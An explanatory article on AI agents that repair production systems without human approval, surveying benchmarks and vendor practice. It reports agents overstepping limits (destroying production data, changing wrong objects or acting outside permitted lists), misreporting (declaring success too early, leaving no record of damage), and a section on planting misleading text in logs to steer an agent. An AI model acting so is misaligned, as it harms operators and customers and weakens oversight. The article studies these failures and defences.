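# The reliability of AI agents that repair production systems without human approval

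## What a closed operations loop is and how AI agents run one

A closed operations loop is automation that detects a problem in a running computer service, diagnoses it, changes the system and checks the result, with no human decision in between. Simple versions have existed for years. For example, Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs across clusters of machines, keeps comparing the number of running copies of a program with the number its operators asked for, and starts replacements when copies die. More recently, companies have started handing the whole loop to AI agents. An agent here is a language model that uses software tools and chooses each query or action based on the results of earlier ones.

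On-call engineers have traditionally done this work as part of site reliability engineering (SRE), the discipline of keeping large online services running. Speed is one reason to automate it. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), an account from Microsoft's cloud networking group, reports that network failures can spread within seconds, while people need minutes to hours to investigate. Another reason is the volume of changes. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues at Google, describes organisations that want up to four times the productivity from AI coding assistants, and argues that human review and manual operations cannot keep pace with the resulting number of changes.

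### Faults, symptoms and incidents

Engineers distinguish what is broken from the signs of it. The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain of terms from older research on dependable systems. A fault is a condition that can cause incorrect behaviour. An error is the resulting incorrect internal state, and a failure is the point at which the delivered service departs from its specification. A symptom is whatever monitoring or users can see of these. Symptoms often appear some distance from the fault because services call one another, queue work and retry failed calls. For example, a healthy service waiting on a broken one can look worse than the broken one.

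A service-level objective (SLO) is a stated target for service behaviour, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding. At ten million requests a month, that target allows ten thousand failures, which engineers call the error budget. An incident is a period in which a service misses its target or is at credible risk of missing it. A fault can therefore remain in a system for months without causing an incident, and can still be there after an incident it caused has ended.

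Engineers and agents learn about a running service from telemetry, the data it emits. In a survey of language models in IT operations, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) sort telemetry into metrics, logs and traces. Metrics are measurements such as processor load or memory use, logs record individual events, and a trace follows one request through the services that handle it. All three have gaps. Operators record only a sample of traces, averages hide short spikes, and clocks on different machines show different times. Zhao and colleagues point out that reasoning cannot recover information that nobody collected.

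A repair is any change made to end an incident. It can be a mitigation, which stops the harm but leaves the fault, or a root-cause repair, which removes the fault. Mitigation is often the right first step because users care about the outage, not its explanation. "Root cause" is an imprecise term, and Zhao and colleagues define it practically as the earliest condition in the investigated chain that an operator could have acted on. The last step is verification, the check that the service has recovered and will stay recovered. Whether it will stay recovered is harder to verify because telemetry only covers the past.

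### The autonomic loop

The standard description of such a loop comes from *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003). IBM, where both worked, had warned in 2001 that software was becoming too complex for people to manage, and had proposed systems that would manage themselves. Autonomic computing is named after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention.

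Their basic unit consists of a managed element, which might be a disk, a database or a whole application, and an autonomic manager that controls it. The manager monitors the element, analyses what it observes, plans a change and executes it. All four activities use a shared store of knowledge, such as how the system fits together. The manager then returns to monitoring, which closes the loop.

Kephart and Chess give the example of an accounting system that installs five new software modules by itself. Minutes later, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately reverts to its old version. A diagnostic component then uses log files and a map of the dependencies between modules to identify which of the three caused the fault. It sends a ticket to a developer, who debugs the module. The system therefore mitigates the problem before diagnosing it, and a person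 repairs the root cause. In their account of self-healing, the system also makes the repair if it can match its diagnosis to a known patch, which it installs before testing again. If no patch exists, it alerts a programmer.

In their diagram, retesting and the next round of monitoring serve to check a repair, with no separate step for it. Newer designs often add one. Malik describes four agents in Azure's network operations, which handle intake, planning, execution and verification. The verification agent runs health checks suited to the type of incident, compares the device's state with the outcome predicted in the plan, and watches for a relapse over a set period. If the checks fail, it triggers a rollback, a return to an earlier version or state.

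### What changes when an agent picks the next step

Most automation between those two designs followed the same fixed steps for every incident, taking in data and producing a score or a ranking. Zhang and colleagues found that earlier machine-learning work on automatic repair mostly stopped at sorting incidents or recommending solutions.

An agent's path depends on what it finds. It can look up traces after seeing slow responses, inspect a recent deployment if several services remain under suspicion, or stop and call a person when the evidence runs out. For Zhao and colleagues this is the defining property of an operational agent, more than any fluency in language. They express the agent's choice as a formula, which in simplified notation reads

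$$\text{decision} \sim \pi(\text{causes},\ \text{observations},\ \text{dependencies},\ \text{knowledge},\ \text{tools},\ \text{permissions})$$

The letter π stands for the agent's policy, which chooses the next step from these inputs. The causes are what the agent currently thinks might be wrong, the observations are everything it has seen so far, and the dependencies are a map of which services rely on which. Its knowledge includes written procedures and past incidents. The decision may be to run a query or a test, act on the system, call for human help or stop. The formula comes with a constraint that any action must belong to the set the agent may take at that moment without asking a person. More evidence can make the agent surer of its diagnosis, but it cannot add actions to that set.

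The wavy sign in the formula means that the agent draws its decision from a range of possible ones. A language model given the same evidence twice may choose differently, which Malik regards as fundamentally at odds with what safety-critical operations need. Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft product that diagnoses and repairs customers' cloud services. According to its documentation, a script runs the same action whatever the context, whereas the agent might respond to the same symptom with a restart on Monday and with extra capacity on Thursday. That flexibility lets an agent attempt to resolve incidents for which nobody wrote a script. It also means that nobody can know in advance which steps the agent will take, and that a successful test is weaker evidence about the next run than it would be for a script.

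### A payment release that fills its memory

Zhao and colleagues show how the parts fit together with an example incident at an online shop. The shop installs a new release of its payment service, which keeps objects in a cache (data held in memory for quick reuse). The cache has no size limit, so memory fills up. The garbage collector, the routine that frees unused memory, runs more and more, and the program stalls each time. Payment calls slow down, and the checkout service retries them, which adds traffic to an already overloaded service. If checkout tries each call up to three times, the load on the payment service can triple. Response times climb until they breach the SLO, and customers abandon their orders.

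An agent working through the loop on this incident might start with an alert about slow checkouts, which are a symptom. It pulls traces of slow requests and finds that the time is spent on calls to the payment service. That service's memory use has risen steadily, its logs show long pauses for garbage collection, and the deployment record lists a new release shortly before the rise began. The agent has now identified a plausible fault and at least two possible repairs.

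The agent could restart the payment service. This empties the cache, so memory drops, calls speed up and the alert clears within minutes. But the restart is only a mitigation, because the same release is still running and its cache still has no limit. If the memory took six hours to fill the first time, it will take roughly six hours to fill again, so an agent that checks after ten minutes will see a healthy service and miss the fault.

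The agent could instead roll the payment service back to the previous release, which removes the fault. Delayed work will still have piled up in the queues behind the service, and recovery is complete only when those queues have drained and the service meets its SLO again. An agent that reports success as soon as the rollback finishes is reporting too early, even though it chose the right repair.

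Microsoft's documentation gives a hypothetical example close to the restart branch. At 3:47 a.m., an alert reports high memory use on a production service. The agent finds that memory use has been climbing for two hours and is now at 94%, sees no recent deployments, and recalls that a restart resolved a similar problem on 15 January 2026. It proposes a restart, a person approves, memory use falls to 42%, and the agent marks the incident resolved. A restart at that hour may well be sensible, but the example doesn't explain why memory use was climbing. Both a leaking program and a healthy one would produce a reading of 42% just after a restart, and the return of the January problem is some evidence that the earlier restart left a fault in place.

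### Degrees of autonomy

Kephart and Chess expected people to give up control gradually. As people came to trust it, automation would move from collecting information to suggesting actions, and eventually to making and carrying out lower-level decisions. The same progression describes today's agents. An agent advises when it investigates and recommends, and a person makes every change. It acts after approval when it prepares a change and carries it out once a person agrees. Only an agent that acts alone within limits closes the loop. It may make certain kinds of change on its own but must hand everything else to people.

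Companies and researchers usually number these degrees, and the numbers do not match.

| Degree of autonomy | Papapanagiotou and colleagues (Google) | Malik (Microsoft Azure networking) | Zhao and colleagues (academic survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Level 1 | Level 0 | Levels 1 and 2 |
| Acts after approval | Level 2 | Level 1 | Level 3 |
| Acts alone within limits | Level 3 | Levels 2 and 3 | Level 4 |
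| Beyond that | Level 4: handles whole incidents, including new kinds | Level 4: refines its own procedures | No level |

At Google, a "level 2" agent therefore needs approval for its changes. In Azure's scheme, it makes changes on its own and a person reviews them afterwards. In the academic survey, it cannot make changes.

These scales don't measure an agent's skill. An agent that is excellent at diagnosis but has read-only access holds less authority than a crude controller that may restart one service, because only the controller has write authority, the permission to change the running system. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has one setting for whether the agent must ask before it acts and a separate set of permissions for which resources it can reach.

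### Where agents act alone in late 2026

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Google's AI Operator, an agent that responds first to production alerts, acts alone on minor incidents but needs a person's approval for critical operations. In Azure's network, agents act alone on approved categories of incident. Microsoft (2026) said in August that Azure SRE Agent, used elsewhere in the company, had processed more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 internal services, with up to 50% resolved without human intervention. When the product became generally available in March, Microsoft reported more than 35,000 incidents "mitigated", which may not mean that the underlying faults were fixed.

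Cloud customers are generally offered more cautious agents. Microsoft recommends that its agent ask for approval in production, but a new incident response plan starts in autonomous mode. By default, the agent can only read until the customer grants it more permissions. Ops Agent, formerly DevOps Agent, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, proposes an exact operation, a target and the steps for undoing it. It runs nothing until a person approves, and then confirms that the issue is resolved. AWS documented this feature on 25 August 2026, according to its *What's new*, and customers must switch on any action that creates or modifies resources. In *Supercharge your SRE team with Gemini Cloud Assist*, a conference session on its customer product, Google Cloud promises investigations and remediation plans, which is closer to advice. Published research systems are even more restrained. Zhao and colleagues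 audited 22 and found that only two had write authority.

All of these products include some check at the end, and the result depends heavily on what that check measures. After a repair, AI Operator waits for a set period, then finishes the loop if the alert has cleared or investigates again if the incident continues. With the payment release, a rule like this would pass the restart whenever the waiting period was shorter than the time the cache took to refill, and checkout would slow down again a few hours later. This would happen even though the alert fired on a real breach of the SLO, the diagnosis correctly identified exhausted memory, and the restart, an ordinary response to that problem, ran cleanly and cleared the alert. Anyone who gives an agent write authority needs to know why a loop can fail when each step is sound, and how to catch the failure before customers notice it.

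## Detecting and diagnosing the fault from incomplete evidence

In a closed loop, a detector's alarm starts the repair, so a false alarm can lead the agent to repair a healthy system. Real incidents are rare compared with the number of checks a monitor runs, so a large share of alarms can be false even when the detector's error rates are low.

Suppose a monitor checks a service in five-minute windows, so that 10,000 windows cover about five weeks, and 10 of them contain a real incident. The detector catches 95% of incidents (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm in 0.5% of healthy windows. On average it flags 9.5 real incidents, along with 9,990 × 0.005, or about 50, healthy windows. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore

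$$P(\text{incident} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{9.5}{9.5 + 50} \approx 16\%$$

About five alarms in six are false, so an agent that acted on every alarm without approval would make roughly ten unnecessary repairs a week and two necessary ones. Better sensitivity would barely help, because only 17% of alarms would be real even if the detector caught every incident. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% of healthy windows would raise that share to nearly half. Adding a second check with the detector's current error rates would raise it to about 97%, but only if the two made mistakes independently, and checks that read the same telemetry tend to be wrong at the same time.

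Diagnosis could act as that second check, provided the agent can conclude that nothing is wrong. Benchmarks rarely test this, because they usually put a fault in every case. *Causely* (2026), a software vendor's benchmark study, is an exception. It includes the same application with and without a defect in its payment service. When asked for the root cause in the healthy version, an agent is correct only if it answers that there isn't one.

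### Working back from symptom to fault

If the alarm is real, the agent has to work backwards from a symptom to its cause. It gathers evidence, forms more than one explanation, and looks for an observation that would distinguish between them. It stops when the evidence clearly favors one explanation or when it needs a person's help.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for operations agents, describes a case that shows why the third step matters. The fault is a wrong password on a database called Valkey, so a service that depends on the database can't log in and crashes. An agent looking into the crash also finds that the service's containers, the packages in which its programs run, have low memory limits. Either the failed login or a lack of memory could explain the crash.

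Bayes' rule gives the value of a further observation. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{password} \mid \text{observation})}{P(\text{memory} \mid \text{observation})} = \frac{P(\text{password})}{P(\text{memory})} \times \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{password})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{memory})}$$

If both explanations predict an observation equally well, as they would another crash report, the last fraction is one and the odds don't change. But a basic network check had reached the database while the application's connection to it failed. A wrong password would produce this combination, and a shortage of memory probably wouldn't. If the combination is ten times as likely under the password explanation as under the memory one, an agent that had thought memory three times as likely as the password should now think the password more than three times as likely as memory.

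The agents in the benchmark saw this discrepancy but often still attributed the fault to memory. In one run, the agent repeatedly mentioned the command that sets the password as a possible cause but still diagnosed a memory problem.

### Diagnosis on a live system

SREGym contains 90 problems. In each one, software injects a fault into a running Kubernetes system with simulated users, such as a social network or a hotel booking site. The faults range from a wrong setting in one application to a failing disk. An agent can query metrics, logs and traces and run commands on the system. It submits a written diagnosis, then attempts a repair. A language model marks the diagnosis against nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what it is and how far its effects reach, and the diagnosis needs seven to pass. The model's verdict matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses.

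Clark and colleagues tested two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They also tested Stratus, a research agent for operations work, with two different models. Each combination of agent and model attempted every problem three times, with and without background noise. Diagnosis succeeded in 38.1% to 72.6% of runs.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis, no noise | Correct diagnosis, noise | Diagnosed and repaired, older problems (no noise) | Diagnosed and repaired, new failure types (no noise) |
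|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 60.8% | 28.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 57.8% | 15.4% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 63.7% | 17.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% | 27.5% | 10.3% |

Noise means small disturbances that clear up by themselves, such as a program that crashes and restarts or a few dropped requests. The benchmark injects two kinds every five minutes, for two minutes each. This modest amount of noise lowered the diagnosis rate of the three stronger combinations by about ten percentage points.

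The main reason seems to be that agents pursue the first plausible anomaly they find. In one problem, the front end of an online shop lacks a setting it needs to send requests. Stratus blamed another component with a low memory limit, while Claude Code blamed the system that collects traces. Neither agent inspected the front end in any run. Once an agent had written down a candidate cause, it treated later evidence as support for that cause and stopped generating alternatives. Misleading anomalies also occur without injected noise, since large systems always contain a few odd-looking but harmless settings, such as a low memory limit.

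The last two columns of the table count runs in which the agent both diagnosed and repaired the failure. The older problems are 34 taken from two earlier benchmarks, and the new failure types are 13 problems of kinds those benchmarks lacked. Agents succeeded far less often on the new failure types. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) had already warned that oversimplified benchmarks might make root-cause analysis (RCA) methods look better than they are.

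The size of the fall is less certain for Claude Code than for the others. It succeeded in 48.7% of runs on the new failures with noise, close to its 52.0% on the older problems, but in only 28.2% without noise. Noise shouldn't make a task easier, and chance may explain a good part of the gap, which is eight runs out of 39 (thirteen problems tried three times each). Codex and Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 lost more than 30 points on the new failures with or without noise, even though an agent's flexibility was supposed to be most useful on unfamiliar failures.

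The agents failed most clearly on a disk fault that makes some file reads on one machine return errors and crashes the databases running there with an input/output error message. In nine noise-free runs by Claude Code, Codex and Stratus, no diagnosis scored above 0.22 (the passing score was 0.78), and none identified the mechanism. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy user traffic, or application code that handled errors badly. They never proposed checking the operating system's own log or testing the disk, both standard steps for an engineer. They missed the available evidence, apparently because they never considered hardware as a cause. Similarly, no agent identified both interacting causes of overloads that keep themselves going.

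A wrong diagnosis did not always mean a failed repair, since agents sometimes fixed a system they had misdiagnosed.

GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and a different benchmark gives some idea of how much models have improved since. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), which the testing company launched with IBM in May, has 59 diagnosis tasks based on saved records of Kubernetes incidents. A model that misses any true cause scores zero on that attempt. If it finds them all, its score is the share of the causes it named that are real, so a model that names both causes of an incident and one false one scores two thirds. The best score at launch was 47%, by Claude Opus 4.7. On the later leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56.2%, and GPT-6 Astra is outside the top three. Newer models are better at this kind of diagnosis, but even the best is still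 far from reliable, although it works from saved records rather than a live system that keeps changing.

### Right answers without the evidence

Most benchmarks check only the final answer, so they can't distinguish an agent that named the right service by tracing the failure to its source from one that recognised a familiar pattern and guessed.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, tried to separate the two. They injected 57 types of fault into two demonstration systems, one with 11 services and one with 41, to produce 754 cases. They recorded what the diagnostic tools returned in each case and replay those records, so every agent investigates the same incident. Annotators also listed the facts an agent must have seen for its diagnosis to count as supported.

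In one case, a service can't find any of its running copies because it looks for a label that they don't carry. The requirement is

$$M_1 \land [M_4 \lor (M_2 \land M_3)]$$

Here M₁ is the observation that the service has no copies to send traffic to, M₂ is the label the service uses to find copies, and M₃ is the label the copies have. M₄ is a configuration file that contains both labels. An agent that has seen only M₁ and M₂ can correctly name a label mismatch, but it is inferring the mismatch because it hasn't seen the copies' label.

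Of eleven models, the best on the smaller system named both the faulty component and the type of fault in 78% of cases, and the best on the larger system did so in 68%. GPT-5 scored 68% on both, but it had incomplete evidence for more than two fifths of its correct answers on each system (33.1% of all cases on the smaller system and 29.4% on the larger).

The annotations seem to have been too strict in only a few cases. Wang and colleagues checked 100 correct but unsupported runs by three models and found that 5% had reached the cause by a valid route missing from the annotations. In 73%, the agent had stopped at an informative log message or event without tracing it to its source. In the other 22%, it had guessed before ruling out other explanations.

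Experienced engineers also recognise telling log messages, and are often right to trust them. But the benchmark gives its agents a list of allowed answers, which makes guessing much safer than it is in production. A diagnosis supported by evidence also contains details needed for the repair. In one case, an agent correctly reported that a login service was using the wrong port for its database. It had seen connections to port 34001 fail, but never looked up the port the database was using, which was 3306. The diagnosis earned full marks for accuracy, but an agent acting on it would not have known which port to set.

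*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark, found the same gap with another method. The researchers injected faults and reasoned forward from each one to establish how it produced the symptom. Across 500 cases, eleven models named at least one correct service 76.0% of the time. They connected that service to the symptom by a verified path in 61.5% of cases, and named exactly the right set of causes in only 20.7%. The last figure matters most for repair when an incident has several causes, because the incident may continue or return if an agent removes only one of them.

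Coding agents can also reach a correct program by a chaotic or unverified process. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that this happened in between 0.5% and 23.2% of the runs that passed their tests on the AgentLens benchmark, depending on the model.

Some agents gather the right evidence and then misread it. Wang and colleagues found that with Qwen3-14B, a small model, the agent collected complete evidence but gave a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases. More generally, agents took missing data as a sign that nothing was wrong, for example when a crashed component had written no logs. They could also create false evidence. If an agent tests a connection on the wrong port, the test fails, and the agent may then treat that failure as a symptom of the incident.

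Simply investigating for longer doesn't solve this. In the May tests by Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%. Models that kept investigating tended to also report false causes. Nearly half of the small model Qwen3-8B's tool calls on the smaller Cloud-OpsBench system repeated earlier ones.

How the surrounding software organises an investigation seems to matter more. Wang and colleagues ran one model, GLM-5.1, in several such programs with the same limit on tool calls. On the larger system, a simple loop of reasoning and tool use completed the evidence in 38% of cases and got the answer right in 55%. With Codex organising the work, the same model reached 81% and 67%, but used over 50% more tokens. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 diagnosis runs in *Beyond Fault Localization* and also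 found that the kinds of failure depended more on the agent's software than on its model. In failed runs, agents moved on to unrelated services or repeated shallow queries. In one, the agent reached the faulty service but never checked its metrics, then went back and blamed the service that showed the symptom.

Lu and colleagues then built a prototype with one defence that grounds the diagnosis in evidence and another that verifies it. The prototype raised the share of correct first answers in every configuration they tested, by between 3.5 and 35.1 percentage points. That is encouraging, but the range is too wide for an operator to predict the benefit. Better instructions are probably not enough. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) summarises a five-model study in which the main kinds of failure persisted in more capable models and changes to the prompt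 alone did not remove them.

Records of past incidents do not always help agents diagnose new ones. When Wang and colleagues gave three models examples of successful investigations with similar symptoms, average accuracy rose from 70% to 79% on the smaller system but fell from 58% to 56% on the larger one. The same symptom can have different causes, and an old investigation may leave out the check that the new incident needs. Microsoft gives an example of the same risk, in which an agent remembers a restart from January and proposes another one.

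### Telemetry that outsiders can write

Attackers can also plant misleading evidence in a system's telemetry, because services routinely log text that visitors send, such as the web address they requested or the name they typed into a form. A conventional monitoring program only counts or searches this text, but a language model reads it along with its instructions and the rest of the evidence. An attacker's text could therefore suggest a false cause or recommend a harmful repair.

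The habits that the benchmarks found in agents would make it easier to mislead them with planted evidence. A single planted anomaly can mislead an agent that stops at the first plausible one, and an agent that trusts a log message because it seems to explain the fault, without tracing it to its source, may never find out that the message was false.

Operators can label text from outside as untrusted, or remove it before the agent reads the logs. Labels work only if the model treats the labeled text as untrusted, which it may not always do. Removal is more dependable but discards evidence, since a strange request is sometimes what crashed the service.

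Another defence is to require confirmation from a source that outsiders can't write to, such as the deployment record or the current configuration. This would catch a log entry that lists a release nobody installed as the cause. It works less well for metrics, because anyone who can send a service enough traffic can slow it down, and the resulting measurements will be accurate. Two sources also offer little protection if both contain the same text from one visitor.

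Permissions limit what an agent can do even when it doesn't notice that it is being deceived, because no evidence can expand them. An attacker who misleads an agent with read-only access can make it produce an incorrect report. If the agent is allowed to restart the payment service on its own, the attacker may be able to trigger a restart during the busiest hour, and the permission system will correctly record it as an allowed action.

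## Choosing and carrying out the repair

A correct diagnosis usually leaves several possible repairs. Suppose an agent has traced the payment incident to the unlimited cache. It could roll the release back, restart the service, give it more memory, limit the cache, or stop the checkout service from retrying failed calls. The right choice depends on facts outside the diagnosis, such as whether the old release can still read the payment database, how soon the evening peak begins, and whether an engineer is already deploying a fix.

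### What a safe action specifies

An instruction like "roll back payments" leaves most of this unspecified. Zhao and colleagues recommend giving agents a library of reversible actions, each with a contract that software can check, rather than a general command line. A complete contract specifies a target, parameters, preconditions, an expected effect, a postcondition and a way to undo the action. The table shows these for a rollback of the payment service from release 42 to release 41.

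| Part | Sound version | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Every production copy of the payment service | The agent picks checkout, where the alert fired, or the payment service's test copy |
| Parameters | Release 41 | The agent asks for "the previous release", but someone has just shipped release 43 with the same cache, so it gets release 42 |
| Preconditions | Release 41 can read today's payment data, and nobody else is deploying | Release 42 changed a database table, and release 41 crashes on it |
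| Expected effect | Memory stays flat for hours under normal traffic | The agent expects memory to drop, which any restart would cause |
| Postcondition | Checkout meets its SLO and the queues have drained | The agent accepts a message that the deployment finished |
| Way back | Redeploy release 42 and restart it before its memory fills | Release 41 has written records that release 42 can't read |

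An agent can also find the right service and still act on the wrong part of it. If it deletes one faulty copy of the payment program, Kubernetes starts another copy of the same release, because the record of which release to run hasn't changed. A default setting can also lead an agent to the wrong target. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small language models tasks in a fictional shop with separate production and staging (rehearsal) data. On the Valkey database, every connection starts in database 0, where the experimenters had put the production data. Agents permanently destroyed protected data in 57 of the Valkey trials. In 23 of those, a command meant for staging emptied production.

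Preconditions can stop being true without anyone noticing. Zhao and colleagues warn that a procedure that resolved an earlier incident may become unsafe after a change to the system's architecture or storage. For example, a procedure that recommends restarting the payment service may have been written when the service kept nothing important in memory. If the service now holds unsaved orders in memory, restarting it loses them.

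An action can satisfy the postcondition without having the expected effect, or the reverse. If the agent rolls back at 11 p.m., checkout may meet its SLO because most customers are asleep. The postcondition then holds even if the rollback did nothing. A prediction about memory use would let the agent find out that it had misunderstood the fault.

### Invalid repairs after correct diagnoses

In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured how often a correct diagnosis leads to a valid repair. They injected eight kinds of fault into six services of Online Boutique, a demonstration shop that runs on Kubernetes, and recorded 302 incidents. From each record, a model had to name the faulty service and the type of fault, then propose a repair. Each repair consisted of one of seven operations, a target, and any other details the operation needed, such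 as a memory limit or another service's address. A repair counted as valid only if it matched a plan the researchers had approved for that incident.

Five models that could retrieve supporting material named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents, but only 36.8% to 60.3% of their repairs were valid. Qi and colleagues then looked only at the incidents in which a model had both the service and the type of fault right, and calculated

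$$P(\text{invalid repair} \mid \text{correct service and fault type})$$

This came to between 39.5% and 62.0%, depending on the model. For the same models without retrieval, it was between 59.1% and 75.3%.

The results varied enormously with the kind of fault.

| Injected fault | Incidents | Approved kind of repair | Valid repairs, weakest to strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor overload | 36 | Add copies | 100% |
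| Crashed copies | 36 | Restart | 92–100% |
| Network delay | 13 | Restart | 92–100% |
| Aborted web requests | 39 | Roll back configuration | 33–100% |
| Web request errors | 48 | Roll back configuration | 15–75% |
| Memory pressure | 34 | Raise the memory limit | 29–65% |
| Failed or random name lookups | 96 | Repair the lookup of a dependency | 0% |

The models did well when the repair was a routine restart or extra capacity, and badly when it depended on how the services fit together. No model produced a valid repair for the lookup faults in DNS, the system that turns service names into network addresses. These faults account for nearly a third of the incidents and 480 of the 755 invalid repairs, so the overall results depend a good deal on the mix of faults. Without the lookup faults, the share of valid repairs rises from 60% to 88% for the strongest model and from 37% to 54% for the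 weakest.

In 67.9% of invalid repairs, the model chose the wrong operation, such as restarting a service when a network rule was at fault. In another 29.7%, the operation was plausible but the plan was incomplete or malformed. Errors of this second kind are less serious because software can catch a missing field and ask the agent to fill it in, while a complete, well-formed plan for the wrong operation is hard to catch.

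The models were also little better than a lookup table at choosing repairs. Qi and colleagues gave the true diagnoses to a table that listed one action for each type of fault, and 59.9% of its repairs were valid. For the best language model, 60.5% of repairs were valid on the incidents it had diagnosed correctly.

A list of approved plans may exclude repairs that would have worked. To check the list, the researchers injected the 302 faults again on a live cluster and carried out the repairs one model had proposed. All 146 of its valid repairs restored the service within 75 seconds. But the researchers counted a recovery only when the plan was on the list, so the replay doesn't show whether repairs missing from the list would have failed.

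*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by judging the outcome. Its 106 scenarios use PostgreSQL databases under active load, and most allow more than one acceptable repair. An agent passes if the database measurably recovers or the fault is gone, and if the agent broke no safety constraint along the way. Eight automated systems attempted each scenario once, for a total of 848 runs. They diagnosed the problem correctly in 32.7% of runs and achieved the required outcome in 19.6%. More than a third of those successful outcomes involved a safety violation, so 12.4% of runs passed.

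The best automated system safely passed 19 of the 106 scenarios (17.9%), while the human database administrators used as a reference passed 99 (93.4%). With one attempt per scenario, small differences between the automated systems may be due to chance, but chance can't explain a gap of 80 scenarios. The automated systems averaged 19.6% on the easy scenarios and 7.6% on the hard ones, so difficulty can't fully explain the gap.

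Two of those systems used GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced. In one case from *DiagDBench*, a benchmark from November, the newer GPT-6 Astra worked on a film database in which a long-running transaction and recurring background jobs were blocking other work. Over ten rounds, the agent inspected locks, cleaned up queries and sessions, and refreshed the statistics the database uses to plan its work, but performance improved only modestly. According to *DiagDBench* (2026), existing agents struggle to coordinate sessions that depend on one another, and tend to relieve symptoms instead of restoring the expected performance. The film database is a single case, but it resembles the payment restart.

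### When the instruction leaves the target open

Instructions to agents are often vague about which component to repair. For example, a procedure may call for a restart of "the stuck worker" when three workers look stuck.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do with such instructions. They built 69 routine tasks, including rolling back a staging release and silencing a known alert, and based each on a documented incident, vulnerability or tool behaviour. They varied only the wording of each task, using four levels of clarity about the intended action, four of certainty about the target, and two of potential damage. This produced 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. The prompts ranged from naming a unique object to using a phrase like "the old one", which could describe several.

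The agents worked without asking for confirmation. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than necessary. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agents did one or both in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The range across all runs was lower, at 27.0% to 46.3%, because the agents often asked a question, declined or stopped without changing anything.

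Agents did worst when the prompt left the target unclear. When the prompt identified the object uniquely, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were fully correct. With the vaguest references to the object, this fell to 8.6%, and the agent changed a wrong object in 75.1%. Vague wording about the action mattered less, since an agent with only one possible target can often infer what to do with it. Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would spread through a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

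Whether an agent asked for clarification depended partly on the software around the model. The same small OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's own Codex and in 10.5% with OpenCode, an open alternative. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by providing an explicit tool for it. Anyone who builds an operations agent could add such a tool with little effort.

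Overly broad changes were most common in the areas that matter most for incident repair. Their rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, compared with at most 37.6% in any other area. Services share traffic rules and quotas, so an edit that seems to concern one service can affect others.

The exact rates probably don't carry over to today's production agents. Several of the models were small and cheap, some of the tools were imitations, and each task had only one approved action, so a defensible alternative could count as a violation. But stronger models also cross such limits. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), whose agents included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, found changes outside the permitted list in 448 of 1,948 failed repairs.

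### Faults that come from having several steps

Many repairs need more than one action, and the plan can go wrong even if each action is right. A fuller plan for the payment incident might be to turn off checkout's retries, roll back the payment service, process the failed payments again and turn the retries back on.

The plan may rest on a state that no longer exists. While the agent is thinking, the payment team might deploy release 43, which limits the cache. The agent then "rolls back" to release 41 and removes the team's fix. If other changes reach the service at random, on average once every two hours, and the agent takes ten minutes between reading the state and acting on it, the chance that something has changed in the meantime is

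$$1 - e^{-10/120} \approx 8\%$$

During an incident, the system is more likely to change between the agent's check and its action, because more people are making changes. Checking again just before acting shortens that gap but doesn't close it. Making the action conditional is safer, because the platform then installs release 41 only if release 42 is still running. Kubernetes supports this by giving each stored record a version number and rejecting any update that carries an outdated one.

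A sequence can also stop halfway. The agent may run out of time or lose its connection after turning off retries and replacing half the copies of the payment service. Two releases then serve customers at the same time and may write different kinds of record, and brief network errors that retries used to hide reach customers as failed payments. A plan therefore must be safe at every point where it could stop. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about network operations, where finding the new configuration is only part of the problem and deploying it without temporary disruption is harder.

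Whoever takes over from a stopped agent needs to know which steps it completed, but the agent may not have left a record. In the database trials by Kaya and colleagues, agents left no usable account in at least 20% of the cases where they caused damage, mostly because they ran out of turns before reporting. Operators can avoid this problem by having the tools log each change as it happens, so that a record exists even if the agent stops before reporting.

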